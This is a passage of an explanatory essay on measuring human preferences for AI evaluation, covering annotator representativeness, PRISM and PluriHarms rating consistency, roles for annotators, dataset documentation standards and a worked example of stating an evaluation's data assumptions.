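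1 − p*(1 − p*) − (p − p*)²,

which is highest when p equals p*. One label per pair is therefore enough in principle, as long as there are many pairs.

One experiment compared two ways of using 50,000 labels to train a judge. A judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B, trained on one label for each of 50,000 prompts, agreed with the majority on 87.1% of test pairs. Another, trained on ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts, agreed on 83.1%, so a wider variety of prompts helped more than a precise estimate for each one.

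However, the population in this experiment was simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered in seven roles, including a safety advocate and an everyday user. None of the roles specified an age, ethnicity or country. Two other checks compared the judge's predictions with human preferences. On PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with three human labels each, the Gemma judge matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. On 900 Arena prompts, people preferred Gemma 1.0 to its successor 43.4% of the time, while the closest prediction was 36.6%. These checks cover majorities and an overall win rate, so they don't show how well the judge predicts any particular group's preferences.

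The method also assumes that annotators are independent draws from the target population. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B prefer an answer, a judge trained on a sample that is 90% group A will learn to predict a preference rate of 0.76, even if the population is evenly divided between the groups and the true rate is 0.60. Weighting the training labels could correct this, but only under the same assumptions as the doubly robust estimator.

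Some evidence suggests that trained models can predict the answers of populations absent from their training data. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a study that fine-tuned language models on the distribution of survey answers in different countries and found that they generalised to new questions and new countries. The researchers could test the predictions for new countries only because they had real answers from those countries.

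## PRISM and PluriHarms: whether labels record stable preferences

Weighting can correct for who is in a sample, but it assumes that each person's label reflects a view they hold. If people answer without having a view, their labels are arbitrary even when the sample matches the census perfectly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens often, using two datasets in which the same person sometimes rated very similar texts differently. Some of the ratings are clearly unstable, but the paper's headline figures mostly measure something other than instability, and removing "inconsistent" people can make a sample less representative.

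### Two datasets of ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific. They matched a UK and a US sample, each of about 300 people, to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. The other participants came from 33 more country studies spread across world regions. All participants spoke English, and the full dataset still leans white, Western and educated.

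PRISM participants held six conversations each: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn. Kirk and colleagues warn that slider ratings are noisier than simple choices and harder to compare between people.

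PRISM also tested how the choice of participants affects which model is picked, by letting different groups of US participants pick one model for everyone. The population as a whole tended to rate the models picked by groups of 100 white participants slightly higher than those picked by groups of 100 representative participants, but non-white participants were worse off with those models.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has far fewer people than PRISM but many more ratings of each text. In it, 100 Americans from Prolific rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be. A language model wrote versions of each request ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. No prompt appeared twice. The 100 people do not include eight who were excluded for failing attention checks. On six additional clear-cut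 prompts, the average rating was 92 for the harmful ones and 7 for the benign ones, so most people were probably paying attention.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. He called such answers non-attitudes. Later work found that many people switch to "don't know" when a survey offers that option.

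Psychologists have described a milder problem, in which people do care about a question but construct their preference while answering it. Someone may choose A over B, then give B the higher score on a numerical scale. People also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to AI training data. They propose a spectrum of signal strength from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. A further category, measurement artifacts, covers ratings caused by confusion or inattention. The table shows how they classified 44 cases from PRISM in which one person scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart.

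| Type | Example | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 | 1 |

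The researchers assigned the types partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common inconsistency is.

Some of these ratings may also not come from separate occasions, although the paper describes them that way. On each turn after the first, PRISM shows two answers from the same model, and the two can be identical. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies about investing. The participant more likely saw the reply twice on one screen than had the whole exchange twice. Giving different scores to identical answers side by side is still odd, but it provides little evidence about whether opinions last.

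### Similar texts with different ratings

To measure how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Both figures include differences that could be reasonable. PRISM participants rated answers, not prompts, and in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the answers were different. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different ratings for four of them. For example, one prompt is about how a school records grades, while its partner is about what personal details the school holds on pupils. In more than 100 of the 240 cases, the ratings differed in the expected direction.

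The three remaining pairs provide better evidence because the researchers considered the two prompts in each equivalent. In these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Wording clearly affects some people's ratings, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and a single researcher classified them.

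A person's ratings can also change while their preference stays the same. If someone rates two answers 80 and 50 one day and 65 and 35 the next, both ratings have fallen by 15 points, but the same answer is still rated higher. Choices between answers may therefore be more stable than these ratings, just as Arena voters' choices changed less over time than their "both are bad" verdicts.

### What the inconsistency filter measures

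The paper's abstract states that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. This filter doesn't use the pairs of similar prompts. It uses an inconsistency ratio, which Ghafouri and colleagues calculate for each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance in random groups of that person's ratings.

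The random groups have the same number of prompts as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means a person gives more similar ratings to prompts on one theme than to prompts in general, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how similar the ratings are. The researchers interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences.

However, prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and PluriHarms includes such differences by design. Suppose two people rate five prompts about weapons and five about privacy, with each set ranging from mild to severe.

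| Annotator | Weapons | Privacy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 |
| Judges each request | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.1 |

The second person might give the same ratings a month later, yet the filter would classify that person as inconsistent. The ratio can detect careless answers, but it also penalises people who distinguish between mild and severe requests.

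The threshold was the median ratio, so the filter removed about half the panel, roughly 50 people. The paper doesn't give the exact number, and its discussion refers to removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", which suggests a much smaller group.

The 13-point figure (13.19) is the difference between the two halves' average ratings, and the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful. Removing either half moves the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

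The 18.6% figure also seems too high. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing from the more consistent half of the panel instead of the full panel changed the result on 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure probably comes from adding these, which gives 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent half would change the result on only the 17, or 11.3%.

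Some of those reversals would happen with any smaller panel. If 52 of 100 people rate a borderline prompt as harmful, most of a random 50 of the 100 will rate it as not harmful about 27% of the time. Comparing the filter's effect with that of removing a random half of the panel would show how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

### Noise, ambivalence and context

Even when two ratings genuinely differ, the person may have clicked carelessly, been torn between two considerations, or noticed something in one wording that the researchers thought irrelevant.

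Inconsistent people gave systematically lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's ratio and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues argue from this that the pattern isn't ordinary noise. But random answers can also shift an average on a scale with fixed ends. Someone whose considered ratings average 80, but who answers a third of the prompts at random, will average about 70, because random answers average 50.

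PluriHarms also contains evidence of stable individual views. Li and colleagues gave 100 of a person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and used it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50 prompts. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was given the panel's average ratings instead. Past ratings wouldn't help if people answered at random. Part of the improvement may come from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores, but that tendency is also a stable habit.

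### Who remains after filtering

Filtering also changes the sample. Suppose a panel has 50 native English speakers, 40% of whom consider a prompt harmful, and 50 second-language speakers, 70% of whom do. Overall, 55% consider it harmful. Now suppose unfamiliar wording makes second-language speakers less consistent, so a consistency filter removes 30 of them and five native speakers. If the percentages within each group stay the same, 18 of the 45 remaining native speakers and 14 of the 20 remaining second-language speakers consider the prompt harmful. That is 32 of 65, or 49%, so filtering changes the majority verdict without anyone changing their opinion.

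Post-stratification would restore the 55% if the evaluator had recorded people's first language and the people removed had the same opinions as the rest of their group. But the estimate for second-language speakers would depend on 20 people instead of 50, raising its standard error from about 6 points to 10.

Ghafouri and colleagues partly checked for this problem by testing whether demographic and psychological traits predicted the ratio. In PluriHarms, they found no clear effect of age, education, income, ethnicity or politics. They concluded that simple screening by such traits would not work. They did not test language ability or report who remained after filtering.

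A small effect on the ratio can still matter when the filter cuts at the median. Women's ratios were higher than men's by an estimated 0.044, with a standard error of 0.024, so the true difference may be zero. But ratios vary little between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the estimate is right and the panel has equal numbers of women and men, the filter would remove about 59% of the women and 41% of the men. This imbalance couldn't explain why average ratings rise after filtering. Women in PluriHarms gave higher harm ratings than men, so removing more women would lower the average.

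Even if the demographics stay balanced, the people who pass the filter differ from the full panel in their average opinion about harm, which is what the panel is meant to measure. Unless the people removed have no views, the remaining sample is less representative.

### Disagreement as information

Annotators can disagree with each other even when each is consistent in their own labels. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. Disagreement about the number of words in a document is an error, but disagreement about whether a comment is sexist can reflect annotators' experiences and beliefs. Annotators also make mistakes on tasks of the second kind, so Kraus and Kroll reject keeping every label without question. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions to reduce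 errors during labeling.

They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one project, researchers defined television violence so precisely that coders agreed well, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama, which few viewers would have done.

Xu and colleagues go further and think variation between people is worth preserving for its own sake. They want developers to release each annotator's labels, as HelpSteer2's developers did after first publishing only averages. However, they acknowledge that separating real variation from error is still hard in practice.

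Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how these choices affect a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts, then trained seven language models on different versions of the data. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on the same number of men's ratings, by 0.035 on the study's measure. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

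The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with untrained models.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters provides useful information. The model trained on unanimous ratings performed poorly, which fits this conclusion, but it probably had far less training data because raters disagreed on about 85% of answers. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping each one, although an average doesn't show who disagreed. The benefit may therefore come from using every rater's ratings, whether or not they are kept separate.

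An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, measured the toxicity. Lower toxicity doesn't show that a model represents its raters better, since some groups may prefer blunter answers. The study's quality checks also removed about a quarter of the recruits, including people who finished in under five minutes or gave identical ratings on every dimension. As with Arena's vote filter, some of those people may have been sincere.

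### What repeat questions could settle

Showing people some of the same items again in a later session would measure inconsistency more directly than comparing different prompts on one theme. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

Researchers can use repeated ratings to separate stable disagreement from fluctuation without removing anyone. Suppose each rating is a person's stable view plus an independent fluctuation. The average squared difference between a person's two ratings of the same item is then twice the variance of the fluctuation. If ratings of a prompt have a variance of 900 across people, and the average squared difference between sessions is 600, fluctuation accounts for 300 of the variance. The other 600, two thirds of the total, is stable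 disagreement between people.

Repeated items are much less informative about an individual's consistency than about the panel's. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. But if someone is inconsistent on six of 20, the 95% interval for their true rate of inconsistency runs from roughly 10% to 50%, which is too wide to justify removing that person. Across 100 people, 20 items each give 2,000 repeats, enough for a good estimate of the panel's overall consistency.

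Where people are inconsistent can also help explain why. If they change their choices mainly between closely matched answers, they probably have weak preferences, which are still informative when someone chooses A three times out of four. If they change just as often when one answer is clearly better, carelessness is more likely. Rewording some items would test sensitivity to context, and a "don't know" option would let people say they have no view.

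Researchers can't tell from repeat questions whether people understand a question as intended. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both will appear consistent. People may also look more consistent than they are because they remember their first answer, or less consistent because they sincerely changed their standards between sessions.

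## How an evaluation should state its data assumptions

Whether annotators are representative depends on what their labels are for. A company that wants its chatbot to follow a style guide needs annotators who understand the guide. If it claims that customers prefer the chatbot, it needs a sample of customers. An evaluation should therefore state the purpose of its labels as well as its target population, sampling method and data split. Existing documentation standards cover some of this, but papers often leave out even that.

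### What annotators are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the evidence model, they provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority model, they decide on behalf of the wider population, and their decision gives the designers a reason to change the system even if the designers disagree.

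Each role calls for different recruitment and a different treatment of disagreement.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Does agreement between annotators show quality? | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgment | Yes | Majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Majority label is usually enough |
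| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | No | Keep the share of people holding each view |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | No | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

A hospital chatbot could need several kinds of annotators. Pharmacists can judge whether a dose is correct, and patients can say whether an explanation offends them. The hospital can set the tone itself and train annotators to apply it. Coyne would let a representative group of the public decide whether the chatbot should take a side on a political controversy or decline to answer. The question "Which answer is better?" mixes these judgments, so Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each quality, from different people if necessary.

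The extension model is common. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to reject applicants for the labeling work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening is sensible for extending the researchers' judgment, but it would be a mistake to describe the resulting labels as the public's preferences.

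One objection to the extension model is that it lets a few designers decide for everyone. Coyne accepts this risk of elitism and paternalism, but notes that the model keeps responsibility with the developer and suits matters of style, where the developer has a legitimate interest. The main limitation for an evaluation is that a high score shows only that the system pleases its designers.

The evidence model assumes that more knowledgeable annotators give better labels, which isn't always true. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which medical experts were more likely than other people to say, wrongly, that a text expressed a medical relation. The experts already knew the relation was true, so they read it into the text. The model also has nothing to measure when reasonable people keep disagreeing about a question that neither facts nor community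 standards settle.

One objection to the authority model is that nobody elected the annotators. Coyne replies that random selection can give a group some authority, as it does for a jury, provided the developer agrees to follow the group's decisions. Another objection is that developers still choose the questions and how to count the votes. Coyne compares this to a government that creates an independent agency and then doesn't interfere with it. Few current evaluations meet these conditions. Arena's voters and Prolific's panel members chose to take part, and developers haven't agreed to follow either group's decisions, so their votes are at most evidence about preferences.

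The wording of the question should match the annotators' role. "Which answer best fits company policy?" suggests extension, "Would most people find this offensive?" asks for evidence, and "Should the system be able to say this?" asks for a decision. If annotators are told only to prefer "helpful, truthful and harmless" answers, some may follow company policy, others their own values, and others what they think the public wants. The labels then measure different things, and no sampling plan can make them represent one population.

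### What documentation standards ask for

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard set of questions. Developers would say whether the data are a sample from a larger set, how they checked that the sample is representative, why they recommend a particular split, who collected the data, and how much those people earned. Answers to a separate question about relationships between rows could reveal shared prompts or annotators, but the question about splits doesn't mention shared prompts or annotators.

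*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) raises concerns about technology built for some populations using data from others. The current template for data statements, described in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024), has separate headings for the demographics of annotators and of the people whose language is in the dataset.

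With CrowdWorkSheets, a template that Díaz and colleagues proposed, developers explain their assumptions about annotators, how they selected them, and how they turned individual answers into final labels. They also consider whether the annotators include members of the communities that a model trained on the data may affect, and whether labels may change over time.

Authors submitting to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, complete a checklist about their paper. Under its guidance on limitations, they should point out strong assumptions, including independence assumptions, and say how robust the results are if these fail. This is the most direct request to state the assumption of independent samples, but authors decide which assumptions are strong.

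| Standard | Target population | Split unit | Annotator sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | The larger set behind the sample, and evidence that the sample represents it | Splits and reasons, but no unit | Who collected the data, and their pay |
| Data statements | No separate heading | No heading for splits | Annotator demographics |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Communities that a model may affect | No question | Selection, demographics and aggregation |
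| NeurIPS checklist | Scope of the claims in general | Data splits, but no unit | Instructions and pay |
| International Network guidance | What the evaluation measures, and the scope of the claims | Separate sets and reasons, but no unit | A "representative sample" of human judgments, with no population named |

The last row refers to *Best Practice* (July 2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It is meant for outside evaluators and covers automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities. It recommends that they define what they are measuring before they start, keep the data for tuning separate from the data for the final result, and explain how they divided the items. But two sets with no questions in common can still share passages or annotators.

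The guidance also tells evaluators to compare an AI judge with human judgments on a "representative sample". This could mean a sample of answers, a sample of people, or both, so an evaluator could follow the guidance by having three colleagues label 500 typical answers. The guidance suggests prediction-powered inference but does not mention that this method requires the judge's average error to be the same in the calibration and test sets.

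A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), is more explicit about estimands. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population, where the confidence intervals are wider. The full report tests 22 models on three benchmarks with answer keys, so its population consists of questions. Evaluations that use preference data would need to make the same distinction between the annotators who took part and the population they came from.

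NIST recommends that evaluators disclose the assumptions of their statistical models. Its guidance on running evaluations is less settled. NIST asked for comments by March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices, and in August it announced a broader framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems.

### What papers report

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025, containing 2,667 annotation tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details. On a separate set of 41 papers, it matched the agreed human labels about as well as the human annotators matched each other.

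Papers reported some form of recruitment for 90.4% of tasks, but a word such as "students" was enough to count. They reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% of tasks and any training for 18.7%. The table shows how reporting changed after 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist for responsible research.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
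| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Number of labels per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Annotators' country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |

Reporting was already improving before the checklist, and the improvement slowed afterwards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist caused a large immediate change. They also found that papers reported less when people evaluated a model's output than when they built a dataset, although those evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

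Some of the audit's figures overstate how much papers report about annotators. Reporting of education appears to rise from 22.2% to 47.0%, but the extraction rules counted education as reported whenever the annotators were experts. Without those tasks, the rise is from about 3% to 10%. Expertise counts as reported for 86.5% of tasks, including the 40% that the model classified as needing no special expertise. The researchers also selected papers by searching for words about annotation, so reporting may be worse in other papers.

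None of the audit's 26 categories covered the target population or the split unit, so the audit can't show how often papers state either.

Company documentation may be even less informative. Xu and colleagues cite Chalkidis's survey of how developers build language models, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), which found that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

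### A statement of premises

The problems in the earlier cases suggest nine items that an evaluation should state.

1. The estimand, as a probability or an average, including how ties count. Li's probability that a scorer ranks the preferred answer higher is one example.
2. The target population of people, prompts, systems and dates. "Users" is too vague if the product has users in several countries.
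3. The annotators' role, with the exact question they answered.
4. How the evaluator chose the prompts, annotators and systems, including who had no chance of selection and how many people declined.
5. The split unit, such as the pair, prompt or annotator, and anything that the calibration and test sets still share.
6. The number of labels per item and per annotator, and the rule for combining labels.
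7. What must be equal in the calibration and test data. This depends on the estimator. For example, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs equal sensitivity and specificity.
8. The check on each premise and its result, or an admission that nobody checked it.
9. The widest claim that the data support. Li limits any claim about alignment to the distribution that the evaluation set represents.

The rule for combining labels can change a score considerably. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A on every pair in a test, and an AI judge always chooses A. The judge agrees with a single random person 70% of the time, but with the majority of five random people 84% of the time. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't compare them without knowing how many people labeled each pair.

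Evaluators should write most of the statement before they collect labels. Otherwise, an evaluator who fails to recruit enough older people can redefine the target population as people under 55 without saying so. Gebru and colleagues also recommend reading their questions before collecting data, because the answers may lead developers to change their plans.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a household-advice chatbot in India and wants to know whether customers prefer version 3 to version 2. It has labels from 500 US crowdworkers, who each compared one answer from version 1 with one from version 2. Of these workers, 250 preferred the newer version and 250 preferred the older one. An AI judge agreed with 200 workers in each group, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80.

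The company then has the judge compare versions 2 and 3 on 10,000 new prompts. The judge prefers version 3 on 62% of them. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives

(0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70,

with a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 0.76. The company's marketing team writes: "Human-validated testing shows that users prefer version 3 70% of the time."

A complete statement for the same evaluation could read as follows.

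| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The probability that a random customer in India prefers version 3's answer to version 2's on a random one of their own prompts. Ties are not allowed. |
| Target population | Adult customers in India, their prompts in all languages, and versions 2 and 3, from January to June 2027. |
| Annotators' role | Evidence about customers' preferences. The question was "Which answer would you rather receive?" |
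| Choice of prompts | We drew English prompts at random from customers in India, one per customer: 500 from August 2026 for calibration and 10,000 from October 2026 for testing. The 35% of prompts in other languages had no chance of selection. |
| Choice of annotators | 500 US adults accepted a paid task on a crowdwork platform. We set no quotas and did not record how many people saw the task and declined. No annotator lived in India. |
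| Choice of systems | Workers compared versions 1 and 2. The judge's test compared versions 2 and 3. |
| Split unit | The customer. No customer supplied prompts to both sets. Both sets include answers from version 2. |
| Labels | One worker labelled each calibration pair, and each worker labelled one pair. We did not combine labels. |
| What must be equal | The judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same for versions 2 and 3 as for versions 1 and 2. They must also be the same against Indian customers' choices as against US crowdworkers' choices. |
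| Checks | We found no customer in both sets. We did not check the judge's error rates on version 3 or against labels from India, or whether prompts have changed since October. |
| Widest claim | If the judge's error rates carry over to version 3, US crowdworkers like ours would prefer version 3 on about 70% of English prompts that customers in India sent in October 2026 (95% interval: 64% to 76%). We have no estimate of Indian customers' preferences. |

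The last row replaces the marketing sentence with a precise one. It keeps the 70% figure but changes whose preferences the figure describes, which prompts it covers and what it depends on.

The difference could affect the company's decision, as it could for the hospital that calibrated its judge on developers' labels. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.84 and its specificity 0.60 against Indian customers' choices, which the company's data don't rule out, the same correction would give 50%.

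### Which assumptions data can test

The company can check some assumptions with the data it already has. It can search for customers or prompts that appear in both sets, and check whether the judge agrees with workers less often on long answers than on short ones. If it does, and October's prompts have longer answers, the error rates may have changed.

Checking other premises requires new labels. To test whether the judge works as well on version 3, the company could ask 100 more US crowdworkers to compare versions 2 and 3. The judge's measured agreement with them would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the check would probably detect a fall in agreement from 80% to 65% but miss a fall to 75%.

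Labels from customers in India would test the more important assumption, but they would also test the change of version, so a poor result wouldn't show which had caused the problem. If US crowdworkers labelled the same pairs, the company could tell the two causes apart. To find out later whether customers' standards had changed, it could keep some answers as frozen references, as in the analysis of Arena votes.

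Some assumptions remain even after the company collects labels in India. Suppose it invites 500 randomly chosen customers, 200 reply, and 70% of those prefer version 3. If none of the 300 who didn't reply prefer version 3, its share among all 500 is 0.4 × 70% = 28%. If all of them do, the share is 28% + 60% = 88%. Such extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply. If 400 had replied with the same result, the range would be only 56% to 76%.

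Data from 2026 also can't show what customers will ask in 2027, although the company can check once the new prompts arrive. The company has to decide whether customers should have authority over the chatbot's behaviour or only supply evidence about what they like, and it has to give its reasons, because no amount of data can settle that question.

### Objections to disclosure

**Privacy.** A detailed description of annotators can reveal who they are, especially in a small group. *CrowdWorkSheets* warns that publishing demographic information carries this risk, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues say that reporting standards shouldn't pressure researchers to collect sensitive data they don't need. *MedFabric* (2026), a dataset for detecting fabricated medical claims, is a useful example. It reports that all three annotators live in the United States, have biomedical training and earned $50 an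 hour. Its creators discarded identifying information after recruitment and released the labels under letter codes.

In the Indian example, the most important fact is that all 500 annotators lived in the US, and publishing it identifies nobody. Publishing each person's age, ethnicity and town beside their label would be much riskier. Totals for large groups are safer, but outsiders can't reweight the labels from totals alone. Researchers who need to reweight them could apply for access to the individual records under a confidentiality agreement.

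Xu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving a range of human views adds to the cost of a dataset. But most of a statement of data assumptions adds little expense, because the evaluator already knows how many people gave labels and where they came from. Reconstructing these details later is harder. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €8,300 on automated extraction for their audit, or roughly €5 per paper, and still couldn't recover what the papers left out.

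The checks cost more, but can be better value than the original evaluation. If 200 randomly chosen customers in India compared versions 2 and 3, and 70% preferred version 3, the 95% interval would be about ±6.4 points. That is as precise as the company's estimate from 500 US labels and 10,000 AI verdicts, and it would represent the intended population if the customers who answer resemble those who don't. At $1 to $10 per label, roughly the range Lambert gives, the 200 labels would cost $200 to $2,000. They could also help calibrate the AI judge for later versions.

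A company may not want to state its data assumptions in full because competitors could learn its prompts, instructions or suppliers. Some secrecy also helps evaluation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping benchmark questions or answers private so that developers can't train on them. But the example statement above reveals no prompts and doesn't name the crowdwork platform. A company that wants to keep even its annotators' country secret can do so, but it should then make no claim about the preferences of users in any particular country. An outside auditor could check the confidential details.

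Disclosure does not repair the labels themselves. The 500 US crowdworkers remain a poor sample of Indian customers however clearly the company describes them. Disclosure may even help a company avoid blame. Coyne warns that developers can present annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of the result, so that responsibility seems to move to people who had little power.

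A statement can still prevent a bad decision if someone reads it before deciding. The company's managers could see from it that they have no estimate for India and collect 200 labels there before releasing version 3. A business customer could ask for the same check before buying. The weak effect of the 2022 checklist suggests that asking for disclosure isn't enough, so conference reviewers and buyers should also reject claims that go beyond the population the labels came from.
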